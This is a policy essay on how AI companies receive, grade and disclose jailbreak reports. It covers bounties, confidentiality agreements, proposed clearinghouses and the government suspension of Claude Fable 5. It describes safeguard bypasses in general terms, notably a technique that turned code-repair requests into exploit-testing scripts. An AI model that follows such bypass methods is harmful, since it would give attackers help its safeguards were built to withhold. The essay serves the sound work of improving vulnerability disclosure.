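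One of the connected recipients is CERT/CC, the coordination center for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for software vulnerabilities. Specialists there review it and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with all affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, so that companies using the model in their own products hear about it.

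Much of this was still a plan when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, which they did not name. For other organizations, it gave testers a finished report and a list of where to send it. Its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it cannot make a company act on a report.

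### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their plan in August 2026. They want developers to make four changes right away, starting with confidentiality agreements. An agreement could still keep the full prompt and the harmful output secret, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other company whose models the jailbreak affects.

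Developers would also publish their criteria for grading jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. A tester who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and its published statistics would include each such case, so the public could see if it habitually graded jailbreaks too low.

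The third demand is for reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Developers tend to invite reports on a narrow subject for a month or two. OpenAI's public safety bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through occasional private campaigns. The last demand is that developers routinely share jailbreak data and defenses with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has already brokered an agreement for this, and publish how much they use it.

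Part of this already exists in Anthropic's program for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit to it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other companies about the same jailbreak. The program pays nothing, and jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons remain under Anthropic's stricter bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5's cyber abilities and doubt that it reflects the size of the risks.

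### One jailbreak from report to publication

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. Nobody has built one yet, so the case below is invented, but it follows the steps they propose.

A translator in Lisbon who tests chatbots on weekends finds a wording that makes three companies' models answer nearly anything. One answer is about nerve agents. She doesn't know whether the chemistry is right, and she doesn't want to ask other people to check it.

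She sends the clearinghouse her prompt, the names of the models and a note that the prompt worked 31 times out of 40. The staff check her identity, much as a bank does with a new customer, and she signs an agreement to keep the prompt and the dangerous answers confidential. They repeat her test and find that the prompt also works on a fourth company's model, which she had never used. A chemist under contract reads the answer about nerve agents, compares it with the published criteria and gives the jailbreak the highest grade. The developers helped write the criteria but have no vote on the grade.

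All four companies and the relevant government agencies hear about the jailbreak on the same day. The clearinghouse sets an embargo of, say, 90 days (Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for a "reasonable time to fix"). The clearinghouse also gives the companies a shared collection of examples for training their classifiers. Three of the companies block the jailbreak within two weeks, and the fourth blocks it in the third month.

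When the embargo ends, the translator publishes an article under her own name. She describes the kind of weakness she found and which models had it, but leaves out the prompt. The clearinghouse pays her a bounty from a fund the companies pay into. It also adds the case to its statistics on how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how serious they are, and how long each company takes to fix them.

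Readers of her article still can't test the claim themselves and have to trust the clearinghouse's tests. This leaves them worse off than open publication would, but better off than they are under today's confidentiality agreements, where the only people who have checked a finding usually work for the company it embarrasses. The arrangement depends on the clearinghouse being independent, but the companies whose products it grades would fund its bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite CERT/CC as proof that such a body can work, since no vendor there can suppress a finding indefinitely.

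The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of the best working jailbreaks, which would attract thieves. In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering flaw reports in one place creates a target, and they designed their tool not to store reports centrally. A clearinghouse can't do the same if it has to repeat tests and host shared examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the hosting should be secure but don't explain how.

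### Whether abusers could hide behind the protection

An abuser can also claim to be a researcher, but under the 2024 proposal, protection depends on conduct, which a company or a court can examine afterwards. Someone who uses a jailbreak for fraud, or keeps it secret to exploit it, has broken the conditions and is not protected. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) goes further, arguing that safety testing adds no safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

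This argument is convincing for the promise not to sue. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to stop someone planning a poisoning, so a company gives up very little safety by promising not to sue honest testers. The promise about accounts is harder to defend. A suspension can cut a user off before the model supplies the last step of a recipe. If the account stays open and a reviewer decides a month later that the user was never a researcher, the user already has the recipe. The point about foreign adversaries doesn't help here either, since one angry person acting alone may not be able to find a jailbreak that a government could.

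Advance registration reduces this risk because an impostor would need a recognized institution and a supervisor willing to vouch for the work. Longpre and colleagues expect it to rule out the vast majority of malicious users, and they are probably right, but it would also exclude most unaffiliated testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's identity check would admit the translator in Lisbon, but only when she submits her report. Their proposals include nothing to stop a company from suspending her while she is still testing.

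It would make sense to require advance approval for tests that might produce instructions for a weapon and to review most others afterwards. The 2024 proposal doesn't make this distinction. It acknowledges that it needs a "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and that researchers should study the risk of misuse empirically.

### Promises that a company can take back

All of these protections are voluntary, and companies sometimes withdraw them. The 2024 proposal modeled its registration form partly on a program that Twitter had opened to researchers in 2021, but Twitter had shut that program down by the time the proposal appeared.

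A company that has switched on HackerOne's safe harbor can't switch it off without going through HackerOne, and can't withdraw protection from research that already had it. HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith. But the safe harbor statement covers only research that the tester reports "while this program is active". If the program closes before she reports a jailbreak, she may have no protection for the work she has already done. She also needs a separate promise from every company whose model she tests, because one company can't authorize research on another's system.

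Klyman and colleagues largely accept the objection. They report that many companies' legal teams are wary of offering a safe harbor, and that several companies said they would not change their practices until the government made them. Leading developers pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Klyman and colleagues report that few had kept the pledge a year later. They therefore asked Congress to write a safe harbor into law. If they are right about the companies, private reporting with reliable protection will require government involvement.

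### When the embargo has no obvious end

An embargo on an ordinary software flaw can end when the vendor releases a patch, but a jailbreak may have no equivalent point. The FLARE-AI paper notes that AI models lack distinct "exploited and non-exploited states". A prompt that used to work three times in four may, after a repair, work once in 300 tries, or only when somebody rephrases it. The developer and the tester can then disagree about whether the flaw is fixed, and both can produce transcripts to support their claims.

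Longpre and Appel would let the coordination center decide on requests for more time, but they give no rule for deciding them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal is better. It lets the tester publish once the developer has repaired the flaw or a set period has run out, so a developer can't hold off publication indefinitely by delaying the repair. The full prompt and the harmful output stay confidential, so publication does less damage if the flaw is still there.

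That works best when only one exact wording is dangerous. If a whole family of prompts still works, a general description may be enough for a skilled attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers can block whole families, but they don't say what the clearinghouse should do when a developer has tried and failed.

A jailbreak that affects several companies makes the timing even harder. If the clearinghouse waits for the slowest company, that company controls when everyone else's users hear about the flaw. If it doesn't wait, attackers can learn from the article which model is still vulnerable. People may also have already downloaded some of the affected models and built them into their own products, where the developer can't update them. The FLARE-AI team leaves to future work the flaws that spread through modified models and shared components. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not discuss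 downloaded models, for which a 90-day embargo would do little except delay publication.

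## The case for letting developers set the rules

Supporters of private reporting want someone outside the company to help decide who counts as an honest tester, how serious a jailbreak is and when the public hears about it. Most developers make those decisions themselves. They forbid jailbreaking by default, exempt people they have approved, and pay for some findings on condition that the finder keeps quiet. Keeping control spares developers embarrassment, but they also have better reasons for it.

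### What a developer can see

A tester sees only her own conversations. If she finds a wording that gets a model to help with a dangerous pathogen, she can't know whether she is the first to find it or whether forty accounts opened on the same afternoon have been using it for a week. The developer can look this up. Anthropic forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts or to come back under a new account after a ban, and only a company with records of every account is likely to notice either. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* likewise says that the company revokes access when it detects someone trying to use its tools to plan violence.

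A developer also knows how its safeguards affect other users. Anthropic explains in its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that its classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of mostly harmless requests that they block so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so more legitimate work is refused. If a jailbreak spreads, one quick response is to widen the margin again. The person who posted the jailbreak doesn't have to weigh the harm this does, which falls mostly on programmers who have never heard of it.

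### The days before a repair

In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it considered the most important threat to be publicly available, highly effective universal jailbreaks that give malicious people "persistent guidance" from a model. Persistence matters because building a weapon takes many steps, and someone who gets one answer and is then refused has not gained much. A universal jailbreak keeps working as new problems come up, and most people who would want one can't find it themselves.

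Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help troubleshooting weapons and designing explosives. A published jailbreak prompt would be useful in such training.

Anthropic also reported that its bounty and other red teaming had found only a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had effective remedies for all of them. If so, publishing a jailbreak is dangerous mostly before it is fixed, and a ban on publishing covers that period. This strongly supports delaying publication but gives little reason to ban it permanently.

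### Who gets to be a researcher

In an authorized test, security professionals break into a client's network, move from one machine to another and write code that exploits flaws, much as a criminal would. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier can't determine from the request. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be honest.

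Developers have the same difficulty with people who test safeguards. If a usage policy exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, abusers would claim it too, since doing so is easy. The company would then have to disprove the claim before closing an account, while the user continued to collect answers.

Developers prefer to approve people first. Anthropic runs verification programs through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to selected partners. These arrangements may work well for a security team that wants help with its job, but they are of little use to a critic who wants to know whether the ordinary safeguards work, because the public doesn't use the version with adjusted safeguards.

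### Who answers for the harm

Developers can also argue that they should have control because they bear the responsibility. If a jailbroken model helps somebody poison a reservoir, people will blame the company that built it, and victims may sue. A pseudonymous user who posted the jailbreak will probably face neither blame nor a lawsuit.

The companies' own conduct weakens this argument, because a company that asks for control over testing on the grounds that it bears the consequences shouldn't also ask lawmakers to reduce them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its total liability to a user, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A bystander who never accepted the terms isn't bound by that limit. But in April 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would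 limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. It backed away after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all ban bypassing safeguards without permission. SpaceXAI's acceptable use policy (2026, under the name SpaceXSI) lists "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" among forbidden uses and exempts only members of an official red team and people with written consent. Davidson and colleagues found that Google's terms contain a clause against abusing its platform.

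The companies differ more in what they do with reports. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that get models to help with biological weapons, and the rewards have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 when it opened its 2024 program and up to $25,000 in a program announced the next year (Anthropic, 2025). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the current maximum at $35,000.

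OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that, in a fresh chat, made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions without triggering its moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent for GPT-5.6 and later models. This partly answers the complaint that developers invite reports only for a month or two. Under its public safety bounty, OpenAI (2026) may also reward other kinds of jailbreak if they expose a flaw that leads directly to harm and that a specific step would fix, but not if they only make the model swear.

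Companies other than these two do not pay for jailbreak reports. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, compared seven developers and found that Meta restricted its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. Google's program for reports of abuse accepted several kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks. In the contact file on its website, xAI asks for jailbreak reports by email and directs ordinary security reports to its bounty program.

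| Developer and subject | How it takes jailbreak reports | Who may take part | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty | Applicants OpenAI selects | $50,000 | Nothing, because the agreement covers all findings |
| OpenAI, other subjects | Outside the public safety bounty, with rare exceptions | Anyone may apply | Case by case | Depends on the program |
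| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Private bounty | Applicants Anthropic invites | $35,000 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Public program | Anyone | None | The finding, once the timing is agreed |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | Any user | None | No jailbreak program, so no agreement to sign |
| Meta | Outside its bounty | No jailbreak program | None | No jailbreak program, so no agreement to sign |
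| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | None | No jailbreak program, so no agreement to sign |

SpaceXAI forbids jailbreaking without written consent but also invites people to email it about jailbreaks, so an outsider who reports a jailbreak she discovered is admitting that she broke the policy.

OpenAI can pay much more for an ordinary security flaw than for a universal biological jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI therefore values a universal biological jailbreak more than most critical security flaws, but less than the worst of them. It also pays extra for a high-quality security report, and says that a reliable demonstration of an attack helps its engineers isolate and fix the flaw. The same is surely true of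 an exact jailbreak prompt, which is why developers want to receive prompts but don't want anyone else to have them. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, describes plans for a security sprint with outside researchers, so the company is not opposed to outside involvement in general.

### Two sets of rules at one company

Anthropic's two jailbreak programs have nearly opposite rules on rewards and publication. A chemist who gets weapons advice from Claude may earn a large reward, but she needs Anthropic's consent to tell anyone what she found. There is no reward for a programmer who gets Fable 5 to help with a cyberattack, but she can publish once she and Anthropic agree on a date.

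The timing supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that government pressure produced the difference, but there is also a good reason to treat the subjects differently. Anthropic notes that security specialists have long considered responsible disclosure of software flaws a net benefit, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers do. If a jailbroken model finds a hole in a web server, somebody can patch it. No similar fix protects people from a nerve agent, so an answer about one stays dangerous after the jailbreak stops working.

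This explains why the chemist should never publish the answer, and perhaps why she should keep the prompt private. It doesn't explain why she can't say publicly, a year after the repair, that she got past the safeguards and that Anthropic took six weeks to respond.

### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

In its published policy, Google argues that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*).

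In ordinary security work, a flaw usually lets one person harm another, for example by reading their email. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot affects only the answers in their own chat. If the model swears at them, it is because they asked it to. Piao and colleagues compare this with a spell-checker, which will correct an abusive letter without anyone reporting a bug. But this reasoning fails when the answer helps the user hurt people outside the chat.

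Google's older criteria for AI reports partly allow for this distinction because they exclude harmful answers already available online (Google, 2023). That exclusion is sensible, and it suggests another sensible rule, which is to accept jailbreaks that produce dangerous help people can't easily find elsewhere. Google chose instead to exclude all jailbreaks.

Its second, more practical reason is that if new jailbreaks keep turning up, a company that pays for each one may spend a great deal without ever finishing the repair. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues find it worrying that companies sell products they admit they can't directly fix. But a bounty doesn't require a complete fix, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep the number of payments down by limiting theirs to universal jailbreaks on the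 most dangerous subjects.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools that Google offers users in its products. The thumbs-down button lets a user mark an answer as unsafe but sends no acknowledgment, and the form for reporting illegal content warns that the company may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method, which an engineer would need, so someone who had found a universal jailbreak could only report the answers it produced, one at a time.

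### How 264 companies handle reports

The large developers are not typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from nine lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web for each company's rules on reporting flaws. For 96 of the companies, or 36 percent, they found no way to report a flaw, not even a security email address. They collected policies from the other 168, and just 48 of these included anything specific to AI.

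The researchers divided the relevant text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and classified each by subject. Two researchers separately classified the same 100 passages and mostly agreed. The team then tallied which kinds of flaw each company accepted or excluded.

Jailbreaks came up in 11 policies, of which three accepted them and eight excluded them. The three are 27 percent of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks, but only about 1 percent of the 264 companies. If one company changed its policy, the 27 percent figure would move by nine points. However, some companies may accept jailbreaks under general wording. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has repaired some AI flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them.

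| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

Companies almost always accept reports about people copying their models (model extraction), which Piao and colleagues suggest is because the company's own property is at stake. They usually accept reports about attacks on their customers, but are much less interested in reports about what the model tells a willing user. When companies explained their exclusions, they most often said that a flaw had no demonstrable impact or was normal behavior for a model. Some said it could not be reproduced reliably.

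The researchers also sorted all 264 companies by attitude:

- **Proactive (46):** These companies say how to report AI flaws, though they may exclude some. Nine give testers active encouragement and detailed guidance, 29 simply add AI products or flaws to an existing policy, and eight offer a separate address without a reward.
- **Silent (115):** These have a reporting channel but no rules of their own about AI.
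- **Restrictive (103):** Only seven of these refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 are the companies with no channel at all.

The labels are less informative than they sound. The study classes Google as "proactive" even though it excludes jailbreaks, and most of the "restrictive" companies may never have thought about the question. The study also covers only what companies had written by August 2025, not how they treated people who reported flaws.

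One result favors the developers. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent included some legal protection for testers, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. The companies that mentioned AI may simply be larger and have better lawyers, but the finding counts against the idea that developers will always write rules purely to silence testers. The bigger failure in this sample is that most companies wrote no rules for AI at all.

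### Marking their own homework

A developer that runs a bounty decides whether its own safeguards failed. OpenAI decides which exceptions to make in its safety bounty, and awards smaller sums for partial success in its biology program "at our discretion". *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says outsiders can't learn which reports OpenAI accepted or why. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found users on the forum Hacker News objecting that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects a submission.

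Developers can reply that somebody has to turn down bad reports. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that companies struggle with the volume of submissions unrelated to security. A company can also use its usage records to judge some findings better than an outsider could. These are good reasons for the developer to grade reports first, but they don't show that its grade should be final. Anthropic has at least published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so people who report them can check their grades against stated criteria, but the biology programs offer nothing similar.

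### Silence after the repair

The confidentiality agreements are harder to defend. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without express consent. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some people evidently won't sign. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was very interested in this kind of work but thought signing was "a lot to ask".

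A company might answer that a resolved jailbreak can still be dangerous. Pliny claimed that changing a few words would make an old prompt work again, and a jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may work on another's. These are reasons to keep the prompt secret, but a sentence such as "I found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in May" doesn't reveal the prompt.

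Secrecy can also make people less safe. Suppose the chemist reports her jailbreak to Anthropic, then finds that it also works on Google's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the agreement lets her tell Google. If she follows the strictest reading, a weakness that Anthropic has fixed stays open at Google, whose engineers don't know about it. Anthropic's cyber program already allows finders to warn other companies, so a bounty program doesn't have to forbid it.

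OpenAI makes a smaller demand of people who report security incidents through its encrypted form, requiring them to share the information "unconditionally". That seems to rule out agreeing on a publication date, which coordinated disclosure depends on.

### When a report becomes evidence

Part of the case for leaving developers in charge is that a company that could be sued for harm should want to hear about flaws early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the fear of lawsuits can have the opposite effect. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a company grades a reported flaw as severe and then fixes it slowly, that record would help a victim's lawyer, while a report that nobody opened might look like an oversight.

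It is hard to know how often this happens. Barton-Cooper suspects it may help explain why xAI never properly answered his report about a chemical weapon, but understaffing could have the same result. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, since the sender keeps a copy. The incentive to ignore a report is stronger when the sender has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the public may never learn that the report existed.

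## The case for government involvement, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A tester who thinks a developer is taking a jailbreak too lightly can tell the government. In June 2026 Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and by the following night nobody could use the model. The government lifted its restrictions eighteen days later. People who want officials to handle jailbreaks and people who fear what officials would do can both cite the case.

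### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, alongside Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the public version. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

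That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to give cybersecurity help that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models. By Friday morning at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios.

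It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

The government and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat", without further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties.

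Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person lives in California. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

### How the model came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no company knows how to build. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

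Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. When the technique does get through, Anthropic says, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

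The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic lists four commitments. It will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test what it builds in response. It will also put staff and computing power into joint research and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

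Most of these promises seem useful whatever one thinks of the suspension. But one company made them to a government that had just taken that company's best product off the market, and they don't settle how officials should treat the next report from an outside tester.

### Three accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's account on X. He said that a "highly credible" partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found a jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and only then did the government reluctantly impose the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the situation by pausing access.

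Officials had other worries too. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls after Anthropic had allowed more organizations to use Mythos. So the jailbreak may have prompted the controls without being the only reason for them.

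The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* adds the charge that Anthropic disregarded the president's executive order of 2 June by releasing Fable 5 without explicit approval. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives this charge little support. It asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before other partners get it. It gives them 60 days to do so, and only seven had passed when Fable 5 was released. It also states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license.

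Anthropic never denied that a bypass existed, but argued that it was narrow and that weaker models could do the same things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the suspension, the company said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried could write that code too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

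The third account comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who now runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known vulnerabilities and some they had planted themselves. Fable 5 declined to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the repairs, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test whether a patch works. Moussouris considers these ordinary defensive requests and writes that this "is not a guardrail bypass."

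Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a hole before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same requests to learn where the holes are. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company had worried about Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate that a vulnerability is real (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). A script that tests a patch by attacking the old hole is much the same thing, so Amazon and Moussouris may well be describing the same output, which Amazon saw as a weapon and Moussouris saw as a repair tool.

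### What outsiders can check

| Who | What they could see | What they have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its own tests | No technical details; it says it doesn't discuss the advice it gives governments |
| The administration | Amazon's report, and any intelligence on who else was using the bypass | Posts and anonymous briefings, without technical evidence |
| Anthropic | A report it believed was the basis of the directive, its own usage records, and the same tasks run on other models | Its conclusions and the names of the models it tested |
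| Moussouris | The report | Her description of it |

Neither Amazon's report nor any evidence about Chinese access has been published. Moussouris wrote in June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. About 100 security professionals, and later nearly 150, signed an open letter against the controls, but she notes that her colleagues hadn't seen the report. The signatures are good evidence that other models could already do this kind of work, since many of the signers use such models every day, but they are weaker evidence about what Amazon found.

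Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It named the models that matched Fable 5, and Moussouris, who had no money at stake, interpreted the report much as Anthropic did. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls partly because it thought the old safeguards were too weak. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the department's own specialists later disagreed with its assessment of those safeguards.

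The administration could still have been right to worry if it knew that a hostile group was using the bypass. Even a technique that adds little to what other models offer is more worrying when someone is using it to attack a bank. But officials have shown no evidence that a hostile group was using it. Sacks is right that Anthropic didn't withdraw the model when officials asked, but the company repaired the bypass within three weeks, so "refused to act" describes its response that Friday better than its response over the whole month.

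Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, so she was too pessimistic about the fix, but she was right about the harm to defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that the model now hands over routine debugging to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admits this drawback.

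### Why a government might have to decide

A poor decision in June doesn't show that officials should stay out of such matters. Some jailbreaks threaten people who have never used the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and that some former members of Boko Haram said without hesitation that they would use chemical or biological weapons. A developer can block prompts and close accounts, but it can't order a power company to patch its systems, and it doesn't know which targets a foreign intelligence service has been studying. CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak makes cyberattacks easier, the government should also help the likely victims strengthen their defenses, which no developer could organize alone.

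Developers also have a lot to lose by agreeing that a jailbreak is serious. When the directive arrived, Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public. Its technical argument may be correct, but Amazon's researchers and a bank that could be attacked shouldn't have to take the company's word for it.

Another argument for government involvement is that these decisions affect many people. When Fable 5 was suspended, security teams lost a tool they were using to repair software, and a British member of parliament said that UK hospitals had been using it too. But if the model had stayed available, an attacker might have used it to harm other people, who are hard to identify because the harm hasn't happened. Developers answer to customers and investors, and a tester mostly wants the flaw fixed. Only a public body has the job of weighing everyone's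 interests, including those of people who don't deal with any AI company.

Officials do not seem to have done this weighing in June. Ninety minutes is not long enough to find out which hospitals depend on a model. The government also had its own dispute with Anthropic, which it had labeled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. But an official reportedly dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her reading of the report. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision. He asked Congress to write clear rules for testing and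 approving advanced models.

Anthropic, too, said in its statement on the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on export control powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground".

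### The process CNAS proposes

CNAS published its plan on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Under the plan, CAISI and the NSA would meet AI developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Staff would repeat each reported attack, try variations of it and test it on other companies' models. They would then grade its severity by how much it unlocks and how widely it could spread, share the result across the government and decide when to make it public.

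The response would depend on the jailbreak's grade. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only have to patch it. Worse ones could require broader repairs to the safeguards, or limiting the model to users who have proved their identity. The most extreme response would be to cut off public access.

Under this plan, Amazon would have sent its report to one office, and word of it would not have had to reach the Treasury secretary through a chance remark on a phone call. Staff would have tried the technique on GPT-5.5 and a few other models. If Anthropic's results are right, the staff would have quickly learned that tools already on the market could do the same, and could have asked for a patch while Fable 5 stayed online. If they also had intelligence about a Chinese group, they could have weighed it against a technical finding that both sides had seen.

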